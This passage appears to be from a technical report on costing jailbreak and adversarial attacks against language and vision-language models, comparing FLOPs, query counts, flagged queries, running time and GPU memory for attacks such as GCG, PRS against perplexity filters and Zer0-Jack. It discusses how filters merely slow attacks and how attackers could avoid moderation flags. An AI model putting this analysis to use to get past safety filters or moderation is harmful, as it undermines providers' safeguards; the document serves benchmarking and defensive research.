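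The search compute per successful request also depends on how many requests the resulting text works on. If a search uses S FLOPs and its text succeeds on m requests, that is S/m FLOPs per request. For example, a search of 256,000 passes comes to 1,280 passes per request if the text works on 200 requests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes calculating, for each model, what an attack would cost someone using FAR.AI's toolkit. Anyone reporting such a figure should specify whether it covers finding the attack, using it once or both.

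FLOPs can also rise because an obstacle slows the search without stopping it. Boreiko and colleagues placed two filters in front of Llama 2 7B to reject unnatural text. One looks up how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, and the other runs the language model itself to measure how surprising the text is. They adapted PRS to each filter and tested it on 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median TFLOPs |
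|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,200 |
| Frequencies of token pairs | 62% | 51,700 |
| The language model's own estimate | 62% | 234,000 |

With a limit of 100,000 TFLOPs, the second filter would look much safer. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness, since the attack succeeds just as often when it has enough compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that a defence can protect a model by increasing the compute an attack needs, as well as by making the attack fail. Which view is right depends on the attacker's compute budget. Here the increase is small. At half the peak speed of an L40S, a data-centre GPU, the attack would take about 22 minutes instead of 5.

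### Calls of unequal price

Counting calls assumes that each one costs the attacker the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is wrong for systems that look for prohibited content. If the system flags an upload, the attacker may lose the account, while an upload that passes has almost no consequences. They write the cost of an attack as

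total queries × base price + flagged queries × extra price for being flagged

Label-only attacks were run on an ImageNet classifier to measure how common flagged queries are, with the original label treated as the prohibited one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median change to the image to a fixed size.

| Attack | Limit | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
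|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Counting only flagged queries changes the gaps between these attacks but not their ranking. OPT makes 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones. The Boundary Attack makes 1.6 times as many queries as Sign-OPT but 2.5 times as many flagged ones. HopSkipJump makes 11 times as many queries as RayS but only 7 times as many flagged ones. Because prices differ between services, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both counts.

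In many of their own comparisons, they set the base price to zero. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this can hide an enormous number of ordinary queries. They set the price of an unflagged query to 1 and the price of a flagged query to c, which gives

cost = unflagged queries + c × flagged queries

In their example, a social network allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. An attack designed to avoid flags might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the unflagged ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit.

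Under these assumptions, one flagged query uses a tenth of an account and one unflagged query uses 1/2,400, so c is 240. At that ratio, trading flagged queries for unflagged ones soon stops being worthwhile. Debenedetti and colleagues' most cautious ℓ2 attack cuts the flagged queries of HopSkipJump by a factor of at most 1.8 but makes at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. Starting from 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries, it would save flagged queries equivalent to about 102,000 unflagged ones but add about 279,000 unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query would have to count for about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one before the exchange became worthwhile.

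An attacker could instead keep one account and wait each day for the limit to reset. A million posts would then take 417 days, a delay that counts of FLOPs or calls would not measure.

### The case for time

Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about what they can achieve in the time they have rather than in a fixed number of iterations. They tested this with attacks that run entirely on surrogate models and try to make a target network choose a particular wrong label. After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. When each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images, MIDI-FGSM did better because it ran nearly twice as fast.

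Stopping at the usual 40 iterations also made MIDI-FGSM look much weaker than it was. It succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time at that point, but nearly 80 per cent of the time when it ran for long enough. The longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of a rival, Admix-FGSM.

Running time reflects many things that the FLOP formula leaves out, such as moving data, waiting for a service to respond and inefficient code, so it depends on the hardware and the program as well as the attack. In AttackBench, two attacks with nearly equal numbers of passes differed in running time by a factor of about 2.5. Ehghaghi and colleagues warn that hardware and batching can change running time by orders of magnitude.

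Generating text can take more than a hundred times as long as scoring it, even when the arithmetic is the same. By the formula, an eight-billion-parameter model needs 4 TFLOPs to score 250 tokens or to generate them. An L40S, the GPU that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, could score the tokens in a few hundredths of a second because it processes them together. To generate them, it has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token, which takes about 19 milliseconds each time, or 4.6 seconds in total. Generating many responses in one batch reduces the time per response because each read of the weights serves the whole batch.

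GCG mostly scores text, while PAIR and JailBroken mostly generate it or run a judge on it. On a single L40S GPU, GCG took 3 to 10 hours per model for 200 requests, and the other two took 30 minutes to an hour. GCG took 3 to 20 times as long. That range is wide enough to include its 6.5-fold and 13-fold disadvantages in arithmetic on the Tulu model.

Parallel hardware favours zeroth-order attacks. The forward passes for different random directions are independent, so an attacker with 100 GPUs can evaluate 50 directions, at two passes each, in the time of one pass. A white-box attacker has to finish the forward pass before starting the backward pass. If the forward and backward passes take equally long, the zeroth-order step takes half as long as the white-box step but uses 50 times as much arithmetic. It will usually make less progress, because 50 random directions capture only a small part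 of the gradient with respect to a large image.

### Choosing the unit for the question

The units attribute the same events differently:

| Event | Target calls | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model generates a response | 1 | Unknown | Includes the wait for the service |
| The attacker runs a backward pass on a private copy | 0 | Counted | Depends on hardware |
| A second model rewrites the request | 0 | Counted | Depends on hardware |
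| The service flags a call | 1, as for any other call | No difference | No difference until the provider acts |
| The attacker copies a successful text from a table | 0 | 0 | Almost 0 |

Someone who holds the weights and wants to know which attack optimises better should compare arithmetic, because nobody limits or monitors their calls. When both attacks use only the target network on inputs of equal length, forward-pass equivalents give the same ranking as FLOPs and are easier to check. The total should include a judge's arithmetic if the attack uses its verdicts to choose the next step, but not if researchers add the judge only to score the results. Time measures only which program finishes first on a particular machine.

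For an attacker without the weights, target calls matter most, because the attacker's own computation cannot provide more of them once a provider cuts off access. Calls that the service flags should be counted separately wherever flags have consequences. The attacker's own computation still matters, but combining it with target calls into one total would require an exchange rate that differs for every attacker. He et al. therefore treat one attack as better than another only if it uses fewer target calls or fewer calls to the attacker's models, and no more of the other. Among the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that use a second language model, none was best on both counts at every success rate they examined.

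The MiniGPT-4 experiment in *Zer0-Jack* can address either question. The researchers had the weights, so they could compare the two attacks by counting passes. Against a closed service that returned the necessary probabilities, each forward pass of the zeroth-order search would be a target call, for a total of 110 or 5,390. The white-box attack could not run against such a service.

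## What occupies memory during an attack

An attack's memory requirement is its peak memory, the largest amount in use at any moment, because the program crashes if the peak exceeds what the accelerator has. Unlike arithmetic, memory doesn't add up over the whole attack. A program can free the results of one step before it starts the next, so a thousand steps need no more memory than one.

The table shows roughly what each kind of attack holds in memory for one input to a hypothetical vision-language model. The model has seven billion parameters, as in the Zer0-Jack comparison, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. It processes 700 tokens, including those that represent the image.

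| Part | White-box gradient attack | Zeroth-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Activations kept for the backward pass | Up to 5.6 GB | None |
| Temporary buffers | Under 0.2 GB | About 0.09 GB |
| Output scores | 0.09 GB, plus their gradient | 0.09 GB |
| Cached keys and values | 0.37 GB, optional | 0.37 GB, optional |
| Input gradient or random direction | Under 1 MB | Under 1 MB |
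| Weight gradients and optimiser state | None needed | None needed |
| Framework overhead | Depends on software | Depends on software |

The model produces an output score for each of the 32,000 word fragments in its vocabulary at each of the 700 positions. A program can skip most of these scores by computing them only at the positions the loss uses. Keys and values are results from earlier tokens that attention uses. Caching them speeds up text generation and takes about 0.5 MB per token in this model, but scoring a fixed text once needs no cache. Framework overhead includes the GPU driver's working memory and memory that the software has reserved but isn't using.

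A forward-only run can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, so its temporary memory hardly depends on the number of layers. This holds only if the program turns off gradient recording. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, ran forward passes through stacks of identical layers. Peak memory stopped growing after the first few layers when no weights were marked as needing gradients, but it grew with each added layer when every weight was marked, which is PyTorch's default. A zeroth-order attack that leaves this default on can therefore need nearly as much memory as a white-box attack, even though it never runs a backward pass.

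### Why savings from fine-tuning do not carry over

Many of the memory savings reported for zeroth-order methods come from fine-tuning. *AGZO* (2026) describes a roughly fourfold saving for MeZO, which fine-tunes language models using only forward passes. Fine-tuning by backpropagation needs a gradient for every weight, which takes another 14 GB in the example. Adam, a common optimiser, also stores two running averages per weight, which take 28 GB more at 16 bits. An attack on the input needs neither the weight gradients nor the averages, whether it is zeroth-order or white-box.

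Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, estimate the memory for fine-tuning without optimiser state as

- backpropagation: weights + weight gradients + activations of all layers
- forward passes only: weights + activations of the layers that the software holds at once

If the software holds one layer at a time, backpropagation in the example takes 33.6 GB and forward passes take 14.2 GB, a ratio of 2.4. An attack needs no weight gradients, and the activations take only about 2.7 GB (see the layer-by-layer count below). This reduces the totals to 16.7 GB for backpropagation and 14.1 GB for forward passes, a ratio of 1.2. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would raise the ratio to about 1.7, because the weights would take only 3.5 GB and the activations would make up more of the total.

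MeZO also avoids storing its random directions, a saving that an attacker doesn't need. A random direction for seven billion weights would take as much memory as the weights, so MeZO changes the weights in place and keeps only the random seed that regenerates the direction. A random direction for a 224 × 224 colour image takes only 0.6 MB at 32 bits per value. Zer0-Jack's patches reduce that to 12 KB, but this saving is negligible next to the 14 GB of weights.

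### Activations in a transformer layer

The 5.6 GB of activations comes from a formula in Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. For one transformer layer, training stores about

sbh (34 + 5as/h) bytes

where s is the number of tokens, b the batch size, h the width of the layer and a the number of attention heads. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention computation, and the example model has 32. With 700 tokens and a batch of one, the calculation is

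- sbh = 700 × 1 × 4,096 = 2.87 million
- 5as/h = 5 × 32 × 700 / 4,096 = 27.3
- one layer: 2.87 million × 61.3 = 176 MB
- 32 layers: 5.6 GB

The first term, 34sbh, accounts for 3.1 GB and grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The second accounts for 2.5 GB and grows with the square of that number, because attention computes, for each head, a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. Doubling the input to 1,400 tokens nearly triples the total, to 16.3 GB.

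The formula assumes 16-bit activations, attention that stores the full matrix, and dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training. It also assumes that the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that processes each token separately, has a hidden layer four times as wide as the rest. The count leaves out small buffers, the weights and the output scores. For the vision-language model, it also leaves out the image encoder, even though a gradient attack on the image needs the encoder's activations.

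Some features of current models change the total moderately. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. With eight sets of keys and values for 32 heads, Katti and colleagues' version of the formula has 31 in place of 34. Models such as Llama 2 have a gated MLP, which multiplies two intermediate results. Backpropagation needs both results even when the weights are frozen, so the gated MLP could add about 0.7 GB to an attack's activations in the example.

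### What an input gradient still needs

Whether a gradient attack has to store a result depends on where that result appears in the chain rule. Beaumont, Eyraud-Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal checkpointing for heterogeneous chains*, write out the gradients for a linear layer followed by an activation function σ. The layer's input appears only in the weight gradient. The input gradient is

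Wᵀ(δ ⊙ σ′(z))

where W holds the weights, z is the linear layer's output, δ is the gradient for the output of σ, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An attacker who freezes the weights can therefore discard the input to every linear layer, unless another operation needs it, but still needs σ′(z), the slope of the activation function. In attention, the network multiplies activations by other activations, so the input gradient needs both factors.

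Applying this rule to each result in Korthikanti and colleagues' count shows what an attack can leave out.

| Stored result | Bytes per layer | Needed for the input gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 4sbh | Yes |
| Shared input to the query, key and value layers | 2sbh | No |
| Queries, keys and values | 6sbh | Yes |
| Attention matrix | 2as²b | Yes |
| Attention matrix after dropout | 2as²b | No, a duplicate without dropout |
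| Input to attention's output layer | 2sbh | No |
| Input to the first MLP layer | 2sbh | No |
| Input to the MLP's activation function | 8sbh | Yes |
| Input to the second MLP layer | 8sbh | No |
| Records of which values dropout removed | 2sbh + as²b | No |

An attack normally runs the model with dropout off. The results it still needs add up to

sbh (18 + 2as/h) bytes

per layer, or 83 MB in the example. Over 32 layers that is 2.7 GB, less than half of the 5.6 GB for training.

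To get this saving, the attacker has to mark the weights as fixed before the forward pass. Requesting only the input gradient afterwards avoids computing the weight gradients, but the program has already stored the activations. Marking the weights is enough for PyTorch's linear layers, which make up most of a language model, but Bhatia and Dangel found that PyTorch's convolutional layers stored their inputs anyway.

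Replacing the convolutional layers in ResNet-101, an image classifier, made almost no difference to memory use because the ReLU functions before them still stored the same values. ReLU's slope is either zero or one, so its backward pass needs only a record of which values were positive. When Bhatia and Dangel stored that record instead of the values themselves, peak memory for an input gradient fell by a third, with no measurable change in running time.

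Krylov, Karamzade and Fox (2024) use the same property in *Moonwalk* to train networks with less memory. They first compute the exact input gradient, storing only the results it needs, and then reconstruct the weight gradients in a second forward sweep. An attacker could stop after the first part, which they report takes two to three times less memory than the stored activations of ordinary backpropagation. For a convolutional network with a variant of ReLU, storing a sign instead of a full number makes each stored value 16 to 32 times smaller.

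The method's restrictions on layer types apply to the second sweep, so they shouldn't prevent an attacker from computing the input gradient. Krylov and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left attention layers for future work. They also describe a version that stores no activations but needs one pass per input value, so it is about as impractical as finite differences.

### Checkpointing step by step

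Activation checkpointing reduces memory further by computing some results twice. With a checkpoint at every layer, one gradient step works like this:

1. The program runs the forward pass, keeping only the input to each layer and discarding everything else.
2. It computes the loss and the gradient for the last layer's output.
3. It runs the last layer again from its saved input, this time keeping all the activations that backpropagation needs.
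4. It backpropagates through that layer and frees those activations.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for each earlier layer until it reaches the model's input.

Each saved layer input takes 2sbh bytes, or 5.7 MB. At the peak, the program holds 32 of these and the full activations of one layer:

32 × 5.7 MB + 176 MB ≈ 0.36 GB

Checkpointing reduces peak activation memory fifteenfold, from 5.6 GB to about 0.4 GB. With frozen weights, a layer's activations take 83 MB instead of 176 MB, so the peak is about 0.27 GB. Checkpointing does not change the gradient, apart from possible rounding differences.

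Recomputing activations instead of storing them takes about one extra forward pass, which should add 33 per cent to the time for a training step and 50 per cent to the time for an attack step with weight gradients turned off. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a higher training overhead, 39 per cent, for a layer of a 22-billion-parameter model because their program already saved some time by overlapping communication with other work.

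A program can also place checkpoints further apart. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) divide a network of n layers into k equal segments and save only the input to each segment. The program needs memory for the k saved inputs and for the results of the n/k layers in the segment it is working on. If these inputs and results are all the same size, the total is smallest when k is the square root of n.

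For 32 layers, this rule suggests about six segments. But a transformer layer's full activations take about 31 times as much memory as its input, so the best number of segments is much higher. Using the formula for training, the totals for the example are:

| Segments | Saved inputs | Activations of one segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 MB | 5,628 MB | 5.6 GB |
| 4 | 23 MB | 1,407 MB | 1.4 GB |
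| 8 | 46 MB | 704 MB | 0.75 GB |
| 16 | 92 MB | 352 MB | 0.44 GB |
| 32 | 184 MB | 176 MB | 0.36 GB |

Treating the whole network as one segment saves no memory. According to the documentation for JAX, a machine-learning library, the program would discard all the activations and then immediately recompute and store them.

Nesting checkpoints within checkpoints can make memory grow only with the logarithm of the number of layers, but it multiplies the forward computation by a similar factor, about five for 32 layers. At the extreme, a program saves only the model's input and recomputes from it for every layer. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives the computation for this method as quadratic in the number of layers. In the example, this method would take about 16 forward passes to save less than 0.2 GB, which is not worthwhile when the weights occupy 14 GB.

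An attacker with some memory to spare can recompute only part of the network. Beaumont and colleagues developed a program that measures each layer's memory and running time, then looks for the fastest schedule within a given memory limit. The schedule can save all activations for some layers and only the input for others. For example, an attacker with 1.5 GB for activations could store full activations for the last 17 layers and only the inputs for the first 15, which takes just under that limit. Backpropagation frees the last layers' activations before it has to recompute the first ones, so the recomputed activations can reuse that memory. The extra computation is 15/32 of a forward pass instead of a whole one.

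### Attention and offloading

Some results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute, and the attention matrix is the main example. Korthikanti and colleagues estimate that recomputing only this part of GPT-3 would save 70 per cent of its activation memory while adding 2.7 per cent more arithmetic. In the 700-token example, recomputing it would save 45 per cent of the activation memory.

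*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the attention matrix in the GPU's main memory. It processes attention in small blocks, keeping a running maximum and a running sum to normalise the result correctly. It saves the output, maximum and sum for the backward pass, then recomputes each block when needed. The additional memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. In a test on GPT-2, it did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention but ran almost six times as fast, because it moved much less data between the GPU's main memory and the processor.

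With this kind of attention, the 5as/h term disappears and the training estimate falls from 5.6 to 3.1 GB. The attack estimate falls from 2.7 to about 1.8 GB. (It falls by slightly less than the size of the matrix because the backward pass now needs the attention output, which an attack could otherwise discard.)

Estimates that include the matrix can therefore overstate how much memory forward passes save. Katti and colleagues calculate that, for an input of 32,768 tokens, forward-only fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up to 25 times less memory than ordinary backpropagation, or about 5 times less than backpropagation with checkpointing. Removing the matrix from their formula lowers the factor of 25 to about 10.

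Other selective methods may save less memory in an attack than in training. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes halving a layer's memory, without slowing training, by recomputing the outputs of Falcon's activation functions and normalisation steps. Most of those outputs are inputs to linear layers, and an attack with frozen weights can discard these inputs without recomputing them.

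Offloading moves activations to the computer's main memory during the forward pass and brings them back for the backward pass. This avoids recomputing them, but the transfer can take longer than recomputation. At 25 GB per second, moving 2.7 GB out and back takes about 0.2 seconds, while a GPU that sustains 180 trillion operations per second could repeat the whole forward pass in about 0.05 seconds. Offloading only the 0.18 GB of saved layer inputs would be much quicker, but checkpointing has already made that part small.

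Moving the weights off the GPU saves far more of its memory. *DistZO2* (2025) builds on a fine-tuning system that keeps the weights in main memory and brings them to the GPU one block of layers at a time. This would suit a zeroth-order attack, because both test images can pass through a block while its weights are on the GPU, so each two-point estimate transfers the weights only once. A white-box attack needs most blocks twice, once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. If transfers take most of the time, a zeroth-order step could take about half as long as a white-box step, although it would still give a much poorer estimate of the gradient.

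### Running directions in parallel

A zeroth-order attacker can evaluate random directions one at a time or in batches. Evaluating them one at a time keeps temporary memory at about 0.09 GB, however many directions the attacker tries. A batch of n directions needs n times as much.

The two-point estimator uses two inputs per direction, so 50 directions require 100 inputs. Running them all at once takes about 9 GB of temporary memory, over three times the 2.7 GB of activations that a white-box attack stores for one input. The two attacks use about the same amount of memory when the estimator runs 30 inputs at once, or 15 directions. With checkpointing, the white-box attack stores 0.27 GB, which the estimator matches with three inputs.

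How much time the extra memory saves depends on the model. *DistZO2* notes that a single forward pass through a very large model can keep a GPU fully busy, so running two at once saves little time. This probably applies to the 700-token example, in which the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. A small image classifier leaves much of the GPU idle when it processes one image, so processing images in a batch can be much faster. Spreading the directions over several GPUs also saves time, but each GPU needs its own 14 GB copy of the weights unless the attacker offloads them.

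Batching is easier in an attack than in fine-tuning because an attack changes only the input. Every direction uses the same weights, so an ordinary batch is enough. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) explains that perturbing all of a model's weights, by contrast, requires a separate pass through the whole model for each direction. Its method perturbs only small added matrices so that the directions can share most of the computation. The design of an attack can still limit the batch size. Zer0-Jack updates each patch before testing the next, so it can run only two inputs at a time for one image.

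The same trade-off can determine peak memory for a white-box attack such as GCG. On the example model, testing 128 candidates of 700 tokens together would need about 11.5 GB of temporary memory, while the gradient would need 2.7 GB for activations. Testing the candidates in smaller batches would lower that peak, but checkpointing would not.

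## Why measured memory comparisons disagree

By calculation, a white-box attack on a seven-billion-parameter model should need about 1.2 times as much memory as a zeroth-order attack, or hardly any more if the white-box attack uses checkpointing. In published measurements, gradient methods use between 1.07 and 12 times as much memory as zeroth-order methods.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) reported the twelvefold saving in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, the paper that introduced MeZO. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, measured the 7 per cent difference while estimating how individual training examples influence a language model. The figures for Zer0-Jack and those from Panchal and colleagues' study of fine-tuning fall in between.

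| Study | What the methods did | Gradient method | Zeroth-order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | Fine-tuned all weights of OPT 13B | 316 GB | 26 GB | 12.2 |
| Panchal and colleagues | Trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, with checkpointing | 11.66 GB | 5.99 GB | 1.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Attacked LLaVA 1.5 7B | 22 GB | 15 GB | 1.5 |
| He and colleagues | Computed adapter gradients for Llama 3.2 1B, with checkpointing and offloading | 3.18 GB | 2.96 GB | 1.07 |

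Only Chen and colleagues measured an attack's memory use. The studies also differ in weight precision, batch size and how they measured memory, and these differences explain much of the spread in their results.

### Zer0-Jack's memory figures

Chen and colleagues list the memory that the two attacks used on six models that accept images. The last column below gives the size of the language model's weights at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and is not from their paper.

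| Model | Image width (pixels) | White-box (GB) | Zer0-Jack (GB) | 16-bit weights, calculated (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 224 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 224 | 31 | 22 | 26 |
| MiniGPT-4 70B | 224 | Out of memory | 63 | 140 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 336 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 336 | 39 | 25 | 26 |
| INF-MLLM 7B | 448 | 25 | 17 | 14 |

The MiniGPT-4 figures for Zer0-Jack are impossible if one GPU held all the weights at 16 bits, because the weights alone would take more memory than the whole attack. The units don't explain this. In binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, the weights come to 13, 24 and 130, which is still too much. (Binary units do rescue the larger LLaVA model, whose weights then take 24.2 of the 25 GB.)

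MiniGPT-4 must therefore have run at a lower precision, or with some of its weights in main memory or on another GPU. Eight-bit weights would take 7, 13 and 70 GB, which fits the two smaller models but not the largest. Four-bit weights would fit all three, but would leave 6.5, 15.5 and 28 GB for everything else, which is a lot for an attack that only runs forward passes. Most likely, the precision or where the weights were stored differed from row to row.

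That is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' statement that Zer0-Jack can attack 13-billion-parameter models on a single RTX 4090 "without any quantization", meaning without lowering the precision. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, too little for the 16-bit weights of a model that size, and they report 25 GB for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

The precision of the weights changes the ratio between two attacks' memory use even when the difference in gigabytes stays the same. On the smaller LLaVA model, the white-box attack used 22 GB and Zer0-Jack used 15 GB, a ratio of 1.5. Eight-bit weights would take 7 GB off both figures, leaving 15 and 8 GB, and raise the ratio to 1.9. The difference between the attacks, which is 7 GB in both cases, is a better measure of the memory that backpropagation adds, provided that both attacks loaded the weights in the same way.

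This difference is close to the 5.6 GB of activations estimated for a training pass over 700 tokens in a model of this size, and the image encoder's activations could account for some of the rest. An attack that marks the weights as fixed should store only about 2.7 GB of activations for the language model, so the white-box program may have kept activations needed only for training. It can't have kept a full set of 16-bit weight gradients, because those would have added 14 GB.

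Chen and colleagues report no white-box run with checkpointing. For the 700-token example, checkpointing cuts the estimated activation memory to about 0.4 GB. If it worked as well on the LLaVA model, including its image encoder, the white-box attack would need roughly 15.5 GB, compared with 15 GB for Zer0-Jack. Nobody appears to have tested this, though the public code would make it easy.

The MiniGPT-4 rows are harder to reconcile with one another. A typical 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers of width 5,120, and a typical seven-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of width 4,096, so the larger model's activations should take about 1.6 times as much memory. In the table, the white-box attack's extra memory doubles between these sizes for LLaVA, from 7 to 14 GB, but rises ninefold for MiniGPT-4, from 1 to 9 GB.

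The paper's appendix gives a different figure for the white-box attack on MiniGPT-4, about 19 GB instead of 11, but the same 10 GB for Zer0-Jack. Zer0-Jack therefore saves 9 per cent of the memory if 11 GB is right and 47 per cent if 19 GB is. The appendix labels its figures as averages, but that can't explain the higher one, because an average can't exceed the peak of the same run. The 19 GB figure is also no easier to reconcile with the result for the larger model, since the white-box attack would then need 9 GB more than Zer0-Jack at both sizes. A difference of only 1 GB could be right, because MiniGPT-4 condenses each image into a few dozen tokens while LLaVA 1.5 uses several hundred, but then the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model would be the anomaly.

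### Where the twelvefold saving comes from

Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO with ordinary fine-tuning on OPT, a family of language models. For the 13-billion-parameter version, MeZO used 26 GB, the same as running the model, while backpropagation with the Adam optimiser used 316 GB.

Most of that difference comes from values that an attack never stores. MeZO's 26 GB is two bytes per parameter, while fine-tuning with Adam at 32 bits takes 16 bytes, four each for the weight, its gradient and the two running averages. That is 208 GB before any activations, already eight times MeZO's total. Results for a smaller model suggest that the fine-tuning runs used 32 bits. Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter version took 55 GB. These values would take up 43 GB of that at 32 bits but only 22 GB at 16 bits, which would leave an implausible 33 GB for the activations of a single text.

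The measuring tool probably added to the total. Malladi and colleagues measured memory with nvidia-smi, a command that shows how much of a GPU's memory is in use. PyTorch requests memory from the GPU driver in blocks and usually keeps them for reuse after the program is done with them. Allocated memory is the part that holds the program's data, while reserved memory also includes the blocks PyTorch is keeping. nvidia-smi shows all the reserved memory plus the driver's overhead, so a program on a large GPU can appear to need far more memory than it does.

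This effect would explain a pattern in the results for prefix-tuning, which trains a few added vectors in each layer and freezes the model's weights. Prefix-tuning resembles an attack more than full fine-tuning does, because it needs no gradients or running averages for the original weights.

| OPT model | GPUs for prefix-tuning | Prefix-tuning (GB) | MeZO (GB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 | 19 | 4 | 4.8 |
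| 2.7B | 1 | 29 | 7 | 4.1 |
| 6.7B | 1 | 46 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 13B | 2 | 158 | 26 | 6.1 |
| 30B | 4 | 315 | 58 | 5.4 |

The ratio falls as the model grows, then nearly doubles when prefix-tuning moves to a second GPU. If memory had grown in proportion to the number of parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 89 GB, and the ratio would have been 3.4. That is too much memory for one 80 GB GPU but far less than the capacity of two. Yet all five multi-GPU backpropagation runs with reported figures, three with full fine-tuning and two with prefix-tuning, used 78 to 79 GB per GPU. All five are unlikely to have needed almost exactly the capacity of their GPUs, so the sixfold saving reported for prefix-tuning, and part of the twelvefold saving for full fine-tuning, may reflect the size of the hardware.

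Even a ratio of 3.3 is well above the 1.2 estimated for an attack, which may be partly because of text length. The texts averaged 400 tokens, but peak memory depends on the longest text in a run. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, Korthikanti and colleagues' formula gives 2.6 GB of activations at 400 tokens and 18 GB at 1,500 tokens.

Malladi and colleagues ran one text per GPU without checkpointing. They acknowledge that their analysis does not consider checkpointing, FlashAttention or lower precision. Their figures fairly reflect the memory that standard fine-tuning code used in 2023, but not the minimum that backpropagation needs.

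### What remains with checkpointing

Panchal and colleagues set out to correct comparisons that omit checkpointing. They tested three forms of backpropagation, seven zeroth-order methods and six forward-mode methods. The zeroth-order methods included the plain two-point estimator, MeZO, and versions that average several directions or accumulate estimates over many steps.

In their main experiments, Panchal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five text tasks, covering news classification, reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge, and Qwen 2 VL 7B on two sets of questions about images. They also tested OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters and several much smaller models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. In most experiments, they trained small adapters and kept the original weights frozen at 4-bit precision.

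These results are for Llama on news classification. Ordinary backpropagation is missing because it ran out of memory with the batch of 40 texts that the other methods used.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Accuracy | Compute to convergence (thousand TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 11.66 | 94.2% | 652 |
| Forward mode, one direction | 12.21 | 80.5% | 2,074 |
| Zeroth-order, one direction | 5.99 | 73.6% | 2,512 |
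| Zeroth-order, ten directions in turn | 5.99 | 86.7% | 24,250 |
| Zeroth-order, ten directions in parallel | 17.33 | 86.7% | 24,250 |

With one direction, the zeroth-order method used about half as much memory as checkpointed backpropagation, but its accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower and it took 3.8 times as much compute. The accuracy gap ranged from 5.6 to 31.1 points across all seven tasks. Running ten directions in parallel takes more memory than checkpointed backpropagation and is still less accurate.

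Panchal and colleagues seem to have calculated the parallel figure instead of measuring it. It equals 5.99 GB plus nine times 1.26 GB, their figure for the activations of one forward pass. The same calculation for forward mode gives their parallel figure of about 60.9 GB, which wouldn't have fitted on the 48 GB GPU they used for Llama.

The paper's abstract describes the memory use of checkpointed backpropagation as comparable to that of the alternatives. It is comparable to that of forward mode, but checkpointed backpropagation used 1.9 times as much memory as the zeroth-order method on Llama (11.66 GB against 5.99) and 1.6 times as much on OPT 13B (14.41 GB against 8.95). An appendix cites the same Llama figures as evidence that another zeroth-order method has a "markedly smaller memory footprint". The appendix's description is better, since an 8 GB GPU could run the zeroth-order method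 on Llama but not checkpointed backpropagation.

The factor of 3.8 in compute is also uncertain because the paper's figures imply two different numbers of zeroth-order iterations. The compute total corresponds to 8,700 iterations, but the reported running time of 21,074 seconds corresponds to only 2,900 at 7.27 seconds each. (The paper gives the time per iteration as 726.7 seconds, which is evidently 100 times too high. The same correction makes backpropagation's 1,500 iterations match its reported total of 16,691 seconds.) With 2,900 iterations, the zeroth-order method would need 1.3 times as much compute as checkpointed backpropagation.

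On two other combinations of model and task, the zeroth-order method used 3.4 and 5.3 times as much compute. In one of them, on a set of image questions, it still finished sooner than backpropagation (840 minutes compared with 1,240), but its accuracy was lower (77.6 per cent compared with 87.1).

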